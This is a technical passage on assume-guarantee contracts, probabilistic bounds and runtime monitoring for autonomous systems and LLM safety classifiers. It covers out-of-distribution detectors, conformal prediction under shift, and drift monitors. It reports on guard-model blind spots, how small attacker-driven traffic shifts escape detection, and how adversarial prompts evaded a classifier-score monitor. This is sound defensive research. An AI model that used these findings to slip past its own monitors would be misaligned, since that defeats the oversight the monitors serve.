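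Suppose a car has one controller that is valid when road friction is at most 0.6 and another that is valid when it is at least 0.5. If the car's estimate of friction can be off by 0.08 in either direction, there is no estimate at which it can be sure that both controllers are valid. When the estimate is between 0.52 and 0.58, it can't be sure that either one is, although at least one always is. The engineers could improve the estimate, extend one controller's range with more evidence, or have the car slow down to a speed at which one controller is valid on both low-friction and high-friction roads.

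For barrier functions, the same adjustment follows from a result that Jiang and Clark use to space out switches. A state where h is at least η is at least η/L from any state where h is zero or negative. If the estimated state can be wrong by a distance e, the machine is certain to be inside the region only when the estimated h is at least Le.

Uncertainty about the surroundings has a similar effect. Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate recovery region for each narrow range of path curvature. If the upcoming curvature could fall in any of several ranges, the robot's state has to be in all the corresponding regions. The regions for sharp left and sharp right bends only partly overlap, so fewer states are allowed when the bend could go either way. Estimating the curvature from more points along the path reduces the noise but can also hide a sharp bend, and the robot would then rely on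 a region that doesn't apply.

The look-ahead and the thresholds also reduce the usable overlap. Suppose two controllers' regions overlap along 10 metres of road, and the car's position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres. Subtracting 2 metres at each end leaves 6 metres. If the second controller may take over only when the car is at least another metre inside its region, 5 metres remain. At 10 metres per second, a car that looks 0.75 seconds ahead predicts its position 7.5 metres down the road, so the predicted position leaves the first controller's region before the second can take over. The car has to slow to about 6.7 metres per second to change controllers there.

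## Proving properties of the whole from contracts on the parts

A car's controllers also depend on its other components, such as the distance sensor and the brakes. Engineers could check every combination of the components' states, but five components with 100 states each have 10 billion combinations. With assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers check each component alone, using assumptions about the others, and then check that the other components guarantee what was assumed.

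### Contracts and refinement

Suppose the car approaching a wall measures its distance with a laser, its brakes work, and it starts far enough away to stop. Its sensor and its controller each have a contract:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Laser sensor | No rain or snow | The measured distance is at most 0.5 metres too long |
| Braking controller | The measured distance is at most 1 metre too long | The car stops before the wall |

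The controller subtracts 1 metre from the measured distance and brakes fully when the remainder equals the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 4 m/s and decelerating at 1 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop, so the controller brakes when the sensor reads 9 metres. If that reading is 1 metre too long, the car stops just in time. If it is 1.5 metres too long, the wall is only 7.5 metres away and the car hits it. The controller has still satisfied its contract, because the contract's assumption about the sensor was false.

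*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats assumptions and guarantees as sets of behaviours. Here, a behaviour is one complete drive towards the wall. A is the set of drives in which the assumption holds, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. Because the component doesn't have to meet the guarantee when the assumption fails, the paper also adds every drive outside A to G, which simplifies the formulas.

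One contract refines another if it covers at least the same surroundings and guarantees at least as much. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. For example, the contract of a laser accurate to 0.5 metres in any weather refines the one in the table. Engineers could install that laser without changing the rest of the proof.

### Composition in series

When one component feeds the next, three implications are enough, as Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, set out. For a system contract under which the car stops before the wall if there is no rain or snow, the engineers check that:

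1. The system's assumption implies the sensor's assumption. Here the two are the same.
2. The system's assumption and the sensor's guarantee together imply the controller's assumption. A reading that is at most 0.5 metres too long is also at most 1 metre too long.
3. The two guarantees together imply the system's guarantee.

A cheaper sensor with a guarantee of 1.5 metres would fail the second check, even if it met its own contract perfectly.

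Incer and colleagues give a general formula for the contract of two composed components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The part after the comma is the new guarantee, which is that both old guarantees hold. The new assumption combines A₁ ∩ A₂ with ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), the set of drives that break at least one guarantee. Without this second term, the car's surroundings would have to ensure an accurate distance reading, which is the sensor's job. With it, every drive without rain or snow satisfies the new assumption. If such a drive breaks a guarantee, it is in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), and working components never produce it. If it doesn't, the sensor's reading is at most 0.5 metres too long, so A₁ and A₂ both hold. The system therefore needs only clear weather from its surroundings.

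The same algebra can combine two contracts on one component. Suppose a braking system must stop within 30 metres if road friction is at least 0.5, and within 50 metres if friction is at most 0.6. The conjunction of these contracts covers any road that meets either assumption and requires each guarantee wherever its own assumption holds. Merging them instead gives a contract that covers only roads that meet both assumptions, with friction from 0.5 to 0.6, so it requires nothing on a road with a friction of 0.8. Neither operation checks whether anyone can build a component that satisfies the result. Engineers could write a contract for each wall of the corner in Breeden and Panagou's example and combine the two without error, although no controller could satisfy both.

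Given the system's contract and the controller's, engineers can also calculate the weakest contract that the sensor must meet, using an operation called the quotient. Here, the sensor's readings must be at most 1 metre too long in clear weather, as long as the controller keeps its own guarantee. The carmaker can put that requirement in its order to a supplier.

These checks assume that words and numbers have the same meaning in both components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meaning on which the contracts depend. Suppose the laser measures distance from its own position, 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, but the controller treats the reading as the distance from the bumper. Every reading is then 1.5 metres too long, and the car could hit the wall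 even though the contracts passed the checks.

### Circular arguments

Components often depend on each other. A lane-keeping controller may assume a moderate speed, while the speed controller assumes that the car is in its lane. Showing that each guarantees what the other assumes does not by itself prove that both guarantees hold, because each guarantee depends on the other.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two tiny programs to show when this works. One program repeatedly copies the value of d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both values start at 0. Suppose each program guarantees that its own value is always 0 if the other's is. It is then correct to conclude that both values stay at 0. Now suppose each guarantees instead that its value eventually becomes 1 if the other's does. The programs also satisfy these contracts, but it would be wrong to conclude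 that both values eventually become 1, because they stay at 0 forever.

The first argument works because "always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. One program would have to break its guarantee first, while its assumption still held, and its contract rules that out. The same reasoning doesn't work for "eventually 1", because there is no particular moment at which it fails. Similarly, if two drivers at a narrow bridge each guarantee to cross once the other has crossed, both can wait forever without breaking a contract. Properties that can fail only at a particular moment are called safety properties, and circular arguments are easiest to justify when the assumptions are safety properties. The contracts must also require each component to keep its guarantee until after its assumption has failed.

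In general, a circular rule needs an extra condition to exclude false conclusions. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that if engineers can check this condition on each component separately, the rule will either permit some false conclusions or fail to prove some true ones. A failed circular proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and the engineers may have to examine the two components together.

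### When the guarantees are probabilities

Real sensors and learned components sometimes fail, so their contracts need probabilities. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give the example of a sender, a radio channel and a receiver:

- The sender faces a collision with a probability below 0.1.
- If that holds, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
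- If that holds, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 0.7.

The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. Multiplying the three numbers is unnecessary because the receiver's contract already allows for a channel that fails a fifth of the time.

Engineers rarely know such probabilities exactly. Mertens and colleagues prove that the reasoning still works when the probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the level of interference, provided each contract holds for every parameter value in a stated range. It also works for some models in which the probabilities can vary within limits at each step. But it doesn't carry over directly to models in which each uncertain probability is chosen once and then stays fixed.

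When the components' failure rates have been measured, the simplest tool is the union bound, which adds the rates. If a car's sensor fails on 1% of drives and its controller fails on 2%, then at most 3% of drives involve a failure, whether or not the failures are independent. The bound suits a chain in which any failure can break the whole system, but not a pair of filters that can each block a message.

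### Correcting for a different test distribution

The 3% is valid only if both rates apply to the drives that the assembled car makes. Suppose the controller's developer tested it with readings from a more expensive sensor. Call the distribution of those readings P and the distribution of readings in the assembled car Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs:

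d(P, Q) = max over all sets E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

One such set is F, the inputs on which the controller fails. So Q(F) can't exceed P(F) by more than d, which gives

total failure rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + d(P, Q).

The total is at most 8%, the sum of the two failure rates (1% and 2%) and the distance (5%). If the sensor's tests also came from different conditions, the engineers would have to add a second distance.

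The correction is pessimistic because it assumes the component could fail on every input that differs from those tested. Classifier A in the coding assistant misses 2% of harmful chat. Suppose 5.4% of the harmful inputs it receives are mixed messages, which its developer never tested. The distance is then 5.4% and the bound on A's miss rate is 7.4%, while the true rate, as calculated earlier, is about 3.0%. If A received only mixed messages, the distance would be 100% and the bound would be useless. The method therefore suits small, known shifts in the inputs, but it can't replace testing in the boundary band.

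### Why the distance is hard to estimate at a boundary

Reeb, Patel and colleagues note in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) that samples don't give a reliable estimate of the total variation distance. Suppose the company draws two samples of 400 messages from the same source. The samples will probably share no messages, so a message-by-message comparison gives a distance of 100%, although the true distance is zero.

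The company could instead group the messages, for instance by length and language, and compare how common each group is in the two sets. Grouping can lower the measured distance but never raise it. For example, two sets may match in length and language even if one is full of shell commands. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the true distance, while the correction requires an upper limit.

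A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart also gives only a lower bound on the distance between them. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of cases from each set, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 52.5% therefore means a distance of at least 5%, and distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes about 1,500 test cases. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the sets may be alike or the classifier may be poor.

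Near the edge of a validity region, the inputs that differ between testing and use are also the rarest in the test data. In a chain, these inputs depend on the preceding component. A laser sensor's errors may change most in light drizzle, when it is already doubtful whether the sensor's contract applies. If people are trying to get past a filter, the difference between test inputs and real ones can grow after the company has measured it.

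### Mixing tests, proofs and assumptions

Engineers don't need the correction if they evaluate every contract on the same distribution. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on this principle. Its users write a program that describes the possible surroundings and how likely each is, define the components and their connections, and give each component a contract. They then support each contract with simulated tests, a computer-checked proof, or an assumption with a stated probability and confidence.

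The tool calculates many of the combined contracts with *Pacti* (2023), a program for manipulating contracts. It also combines the evidence. If one contract holds in at least a fraction p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂, both hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs, which is the union bound stated in terms of successes. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, assuming that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

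The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. A proof therefore covers the overlap of the two sensors' validity regions, which contains 35% of the simulated cases, and the tool runs all its tests on the other 65%.

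In a second case study, a drone must keep its distance from a wall and the ground in wind. These are the lower bounds on the share of runs that meet the system's contract after eight hours of simulation:

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Bound with tests alone for those cases | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound with proof for those cases | 94.59% | 99.81% |
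| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The 94.59% combines a 95.59% bound for the sensors, obtained through testing and proof, with an assumed 99% for the brakes. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the proof gave a better bound than eight hours without it. But the result allows a failure in about one drive in 18, and it applies only to the simulated car with the assumed sensor guarantees.

The published test counts also give reason to question those guarantees. Outside the overlap, the sensor system failed in 197 of 3,643 completed tests, or 5.4%. If it never failed inside the overlap, its failure rate across all conditions should be about 3.5%. The separate test across all conditions found 220 failures in 3,594, or 6.1%, which is too far above 3.5% to be explained by chance. One possible explanation is that a simulated sensor sometimes broke its assumed guarantee, in which case part of the improvement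 would be unjustified. Tests inside the overlap would show whether this happened.

The drone result is easier to interpret because no test failed. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore depends only on the number of cases, as with the clean test results for mixed messages. The tool simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as successes because the proof covered them. Testing alone used only 1,752 flights, so adding the proof roughly halved the bound.

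Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. This is safe in one respect, since the tool generates each theorem from the contracts and the proof checker rejects faulty proofs, but neither safeguard helps if a contract itself is wrong.

### Working out what a learned component must do

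Engineers often have no contract for a neural network, because they trained it on examples instead of writing down requirements. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculate a contract for the network from the rest of the system. In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway with the help of a network called TaxiNet, which uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

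The analysis divides the system into two parts. One contains the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, and the other contains the camera and the network. If the first part is safe under an assumption A about the estimates, and the second part always satisfies A, then the whole system is safe. To find A, the algorithm lets the estimates take any value and traces every sequence that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. A forbids those sequences and allows all others, so it is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, given what passes between the two parts.

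This assumption can be much smaller than the model it is calculated from. With three possible positions across the taxiway, the controller and aircraft model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

A version that also includes the aircraft's true position shows which errors matter. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and turned to the right. If the network wrongly places it in the centre but detects the turn to the right, the error is acceptable because the controller will still steer left. An estimate of "centre and straight" is unsafe because the controller would then go straight on. A developer can test the network against this requirement, which is easier to meet than perfect accuracy.

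The algorithm settles only the first half of the argument. Proving that the camera and network always satisfy A is infeasible because the network is too large and nobody can model every lighting condition, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking A during operation. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they calculate that the probability of at least one violation approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. In the model, stopping at any violation would keep the system safe, but the aircraft would eventually stop.

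CoVeNN (2025) applies assume-guarantee reasoning within a single neural network. It makes large networks easier to check by splitting them into parts and verifying each part separately. The parts come from one training run and share one specification, and each part's output is the next part's input. Components from different developers have none of these advantages, so checking how they fit together is still necessary, even with a proof about one of them.

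### Carrying differences through a chain

Reeb and colleagues' method applies to a system that nobody has tested as a whole. It needs a simulation of the system, separate measurements of each real component, and a sample of real inputs. They replace total variation with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two datasets using a measure of similarity between individual points. Samples give a usable estimate of this distance, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

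The method starts by bounding the distance between the simulated inputs and the real ones. For the first component, it reweights the real measurements to find the largest possible distance between the real and simulated outputs, while keeping the input within the bound. That distance becomes the bound on the next component's input. After the last component, the method finds the highest failure rate consistent with the final distance.

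Reeb and colleagues tested this on eight benchmark problems with a true failure rate of 1%, five times each. They compared it with a standard confidence bound from the simulation alone, and with a method that estimates the simulation's error by training a second model on the component measurements. An upper bound below 1% is false and could lead engineers to approve an unsafe system. The table gives the share of false bounds:

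| Inputs and simulation | Discrepancy propagation | Simulation alone | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic inputs, exact simulation | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Realistic inputs, inexact simulation | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Biased inputs, exact simulation | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Biased inputs, inexact simulation | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

Biased inputs harmed the other two methods more than an inexact simulation did. Neither method accounts for the difference between the inputs it simulates and the inputs the system will receive.

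Discrepancy propagation avoids most false bounds by being very cautious. With biased inputs and an inexact simulation, its average bounds on the eight problems ranged from 13.5% to 93%, when the true rate was 1%. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are too high for safety-critical approval, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive real-world tests. Their proof that the bounds are valid also requires each component's measurements to cover the inputs that occur in use. If a sensor's developer never measured it in fog, reweighting the existing measurements cannot show how it behaves in fog.

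### Missing specifications and unwritten assumptions

Engineers could derive a specification for TaxiNet because they knew the controller and could measure whether the aircraft had left the taxiway. A classifier for harmful messages has no comparable measurable event to derive one from. The company can put A's 2% miss rate in a contract and combine it correctly with other figures, but it still needs a policy that defines a miss and tests that support the 2% figure.

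A proof also covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The payroll message got through because both developers assumed that their classifier would see the whole message. The contracts don't state this assumption, so every check passes. If they did, the second check for components in series would fail, because the splitting step delivers only part of a message. Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly, and often leave their assumptions about perception vague.

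Even a written assumption can be incomplete. The laser's contract excludes rain and snow but not the dust behind a lorry on a dry road. The assumption holds as written on that road, so the composed contract still guarantees that the car will stop. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the error, but a test drive of the whole car in dust could.

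## Monitoring at run time whether the guarantees still apply

Proofs and measured error rates hold only under stated conditions, which can fail once a system is in use. A monitor is a program that checks those conditions while the system runs. Some checks are exact. In the taxiing example of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the monitor traces the network's estimates through the small state machine they calculated and raises an alarm at the first forbidden sequence. Most conditions don't allow an exact check. No instrument in a car measures whether the road resembles the test roads, so engineers have to infer it from indirect evidence such as wheel slip, and they can be wrong.

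### A violated assumption or a coverage gap

The braking proof holds only if the weather is clear and the brakes work. A car with one controller for dry roads and another for wet roads needs only one of them to be valid. The coding assistant likewise needs only one valid classifier. A plain shell command lies outside classifier A's domain, but this doesn't matter as long as B handles it, so the company wants an alarm only when a message lies outside every validated region.

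A monitor can test both conditions with p-values. Suppose a program scores how unusual each message is compared with A's test data. The company scores 999 new chat messages from A's domain to calibrate the test. Then a script arrives with long comments that read like a request, and 29 of the 999 messages score at least as high as the script. The p-value for A's domain is (29 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.03. Statisticians call p-values based on such rankings conformal p-values. If the script came from the same source as the 999 messages, a p-value this low would occur at most 3% of the time. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, whenever the hypothesis is true, the chance of a value of c or less is at most c. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.20 for B's domain.

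| Hypothesis | Combined p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | Twice the smaller | 0.06 |
| The message is inside at least one domain | The larger | 0.20 |

With an alarm threshold of 10%, the company would reject the hypothesis "both assumptions hold" but not the hypothesis "inside at least one domain", so it can leave the script to B.

Doubling the smaller p-value is the Bonferroni method. The doubled value is at most c only if one of the two p-values is at most c/2. If both assumptions hold, each p-value has at most a c/2 chance of being that small, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most c. For the other hypothesis, suppose the message is in A's domain. The larger p-value is at most c only if A's p-value is too, and the chance of that is at most c. The same argument works if the message is in B's domain, so the company doesn't need to know which domain the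 message is in.

Neither argument depends on how the two p-values are related, which matters because both programs may use the same numerical summary of the message. Fisher's method, which requires independent p-values, would combine 0.03 and 0.20 into 0.037 and raise an alarm at the 5% level, whereas Bonferroni would not.

*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) describes a general method that includes both tests and the cases between them. Suppose the company adds a third classifier and wants every message to be in the domains of at least two. If the p-values are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, the combined p-value is twice the middle one, or 0.40.

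*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes raising an alarm if at least one of several tests rejects. That is reasonable when all the tests compare an input with the same training data. But if the company used this rule with one test per classifier, it would flag nearly every plain command for not being chat.

A weakness of the coverage-gap test is that it raises an alarm only when every domain's test rejects. If the tests for A and B each detect 60% of the messages outside both domains, the combined test detects between 20% and 60%. With ten domains and independent tests that each detect 90%, it detects only 35%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a message is inside a validated region, since, as Hemerik points out, failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true.

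The false alarm rate also depends on which calibration messages the company happened to collect. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that conformal p-values are valid only on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration messages and a 5% threshold, the actual false alarm rate for one domain's test could easily be from 1.6% to 9.9%. With 1,000 messages, the range is 3.7% to 6.4%.

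### Confidence composition

A p-value of 0.20 doesn't mean that the message has a 20% chance of being in B's domain. An engineer deciding whether to switch to a backup would often prefer an actual probability that the guarantee applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, proposed a way to calculate one in three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula that states which combinations of them are sufficient.
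2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on runs where the answer is known.
3. Combine the estimates with a composition function that matches the formula.

Suppose the monitors give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. If safety requires both assumptions, the product rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If either is enough, as with two redundant sensors, the rule gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98.

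Suppose each monitor's confidence can be off by up to 0.05, and the engineer sees only the composed value, the product of the two confidences, which is 0.72. Neither confidence can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.72, and each assumption holds with a probability of at least 0.67. If the assumptions are independent given the composed value, both hold with a probability of at least 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45. Ruchkin and colleagues prove this bound, which is pessimistic because it treats both confidences as 0.72, when their product would then be only 0.52. An engineer who keeps the separate values, 0.9 and 0.8, can instead calculate a bound of 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64, again assuming independence.

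Independence matters much more for redundant sensors than for assumptions that must both hold. If the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 are exactly right, the probability that both assumptions hold is between 0.70 and 0.80 however they are related, so the product, 0.72, is off by at most 0.08. But the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and the product rule gives 0.02. If fog can disable both sensors, the real risk could be five times the calculated one. The proof also assumes that the composed value gives no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor provides. Ruchkin and colleagues report that the assumptions were approximately independent in their case studies, and they prove their error bounds only for pairs.

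A monitor that never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold also never overstates the probability of safety, because the proof guarantees safety whenever they hold. Its estimate of safety may be too low, since a machine can stay safe by luck when the assumptions fail. The estimate is accurate only if violated assumptions usually lead to failure.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines with neural-network controllers. The first was an underpowered car that must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. Its proof assumed a gentle slope and a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, but half the hills were steeper than assumed. The second was an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its proof assumed normal steering and a suitable position and heading, but in a third of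 the runs a fin could jam. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safety. AUC here measures how well a score separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: AUC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUC |
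|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Model assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |

The product rule roughly halved the calibration error for the car. For the underwater vehicle, it was hardly better than the state monitor alone, and the difference was well within the variation between repeated splits of the data. Logistic regression did as well or better on calibration, but it requires data from both monitors on the same runs, whereas the product rule allows separate teams to develop the monitors.

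Despite these averages, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both machines in its worst confidence range. Penalizing overconfidence during calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but raised its calibration error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, it barely reduced the overconfidence and raised the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.223.

As with the classifiers' scores, a monitor's calibration holds only for the mix of cases used to produce it. If fins jam in a third of real missions but jammed in only 1% of the calibration runs, then when the monitor reports 90% confidence that the fin works, the figure should be about 15%.

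Confidence composition was an early way to predict safety during operation, and later research has developed others. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) and *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) both cite the work on confidence composition. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) addresses calibrated predictions for machines that steer by camera images.

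### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. This is useful because nobody can write a separate assumption for every way a message might differ from the test data. One common score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's internal activations are from their usual values, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction.

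Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much such detectors add to a guard model. They trained their own guards on deliberately narrow data so they would know which failures were new to the guards. The seven test sets included jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools. They set every monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The last column shows false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

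| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | False alarms in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

In one family of models, a small guard with a detector did at least as well as a guard about 20 times its size without one. An ensemble of five guards caught slightly less than a single guard because the five guards' scores were highly correlated. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46.3% to 64.7%, but raised the share of insecure code caught only from 0% to 1.8%.

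Perplexity is a poor fit for the coding assistant's messages, which mix commands with other text. Feng and colleagues found that averaging perplexity over a whole conversation dilutes the signal when only a few words are unusual, and a command may be one line in forty. The company could score each line separately, but it would then need a new threshold.

The Swahili result shows how easily a developer can suppress alarms. Adding 20 harmless examples to the detector's reference data removed most of the false alarms, but those examples can't show how many harmful Swahili messages the guard would miss. The company should test a classifier on a new kind of message before adding that kind to the detector's reference data. Otherwise the detector would treat such messages as familiar even though nobody had validated the classifier on them.

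*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic objection that many detectors rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features, neither of which measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar kind of request, such as one to delete last night's logs before the auditors arrive, because it is ambiguous. It may also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar encoded command. Larger models and more data did not remove these errors in the paper's tests. Developers also want to catch wrong verdicts, which they can try to predict directly. In *CorrectGuard*, predictors that learn from labelled examples in a language model's prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar datasets than always trusting the guard.

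Detectors are also poor at identifying the cause of an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested image detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including altered photographs and handwritten digits. The detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily.

### Conformal prediction and its failure under shift

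Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. The company takes labelled messages and calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave each correct label. It then sets a threshold so that about 90% of these values are at or below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.35. If the classifier gives a new message an 80% chance of being harmful, the set contains only "harmful", because the value for "harmful" is 0.20 and the value for "harmless" is 0.80. If the chance is 50%, both values are 0.50, so the set is empty and the system can pass the message to a person.

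At least 90% of the sets will contain the correct label if new messages come from the same source as the calibration messages. This rate is an average, and mixed messages make up 4% of the coding assistant's harmful inputs, so the sets could omit the correct label for all of them and still meet a 90% guarantee for harmful inputs as a whole.

The guarantee no longer applies when the source of the inputs changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured the effect on four classifiers by switching from ordinary harmless prompts to harmful prompts that a language model had reworded. The target was 90%.

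| Classifier | Correct label in set before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so these drops don't show how much damage rewording alone would do.

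The standard remedy is to give more weight to calibration messages that resemble current traffic. A second classifier, trained to tell old messages from new ones, determines the weights. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated old from new perfectly, so every calibration message received the same minimum weight and the threshold barely changed. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions before reweighting helped in a different test, in which the new messages were public jailbreaks. The share of sets that contained the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether compression also helps with reworded prompts.

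Reweighting also can't replace missing evidence, such as measurements of the sensor in fog. Li and colleagues warn in their survey of assumptions that the guarantees of conformal monitoring can't be trusted after a distribution shift. Spotorno and colleagues therefore keep the coverage-gap monitor separate from conformal prediction. *WATCH* (2025) combines adaptation and alarms, aiming to adjust to mild shifts, detect harmful ones quickly and find their cause.

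### Alarm thresholds and detection delay

A threshold that looks strict for one message may still allow too many false alarms over a day. If the assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, all of them inside a validated region, a 5% threshold allows up to 5,000 false alarms a day on average, and a 0.1% threshold allows up to 100. With 999 calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a threshold below 0.1% needs more calibration data.

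The company can also monitor traffic as a whole. Leong's monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 scores with 100 earlier ones by measuring the largest difference between their cumulative distributions. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages, recorded the highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. A threshold designed for a single test would give too many false alarms, because the monitor repeats the comparison after every message.

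In 800 test streams, the messages changed abruptly from harmless prompts to one of five unfamiliar kinds, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800, although some alarms came before the change. In 86.8% of the streams, the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching stream without a change. In these cases, the average delay was about 40 messages with a window of 100 scores and 46 with a window of 200. The delay depended on the classifier and the kind of change. For Llama Guard, it was 28 messages for prompts with an automatically generated attack string and 94 for prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

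Real changes are usually partial. In a simulation where 12% of messages changed, Leong's monitor detected the change in only 55% of runs, after an average of 1,421 messages. A cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time, detected it in every run, after an average of 88 messages. It could also detect a change affecting 4% of messages, after about 930 messages.

Attackers would change much less of the traffic than 4%, the smallest change in Leong's simulation. Suppose one message in 1,000 to the coding assistant is harmful, and mixed messages grow from 4% to 20% of the harmful ones. Only 0.016% of all traffic changes, which is 1/250 of the smallest change in the simulation. The company needs tests on individual messages to notice such a small change. An attack may also make the classifier's scores look normal. When Leong used prompts designed to fool DeBERTa, a monitor of DeBERTa's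 scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

Varied harmless messages can cause false alarms too. Leong's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless messages came from five sources, including code and creative writing, instead of one. The company should therefore set its threshold using traffic like its own. It may also have to set the threshold again after a model update, a problem that *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) addresses for classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

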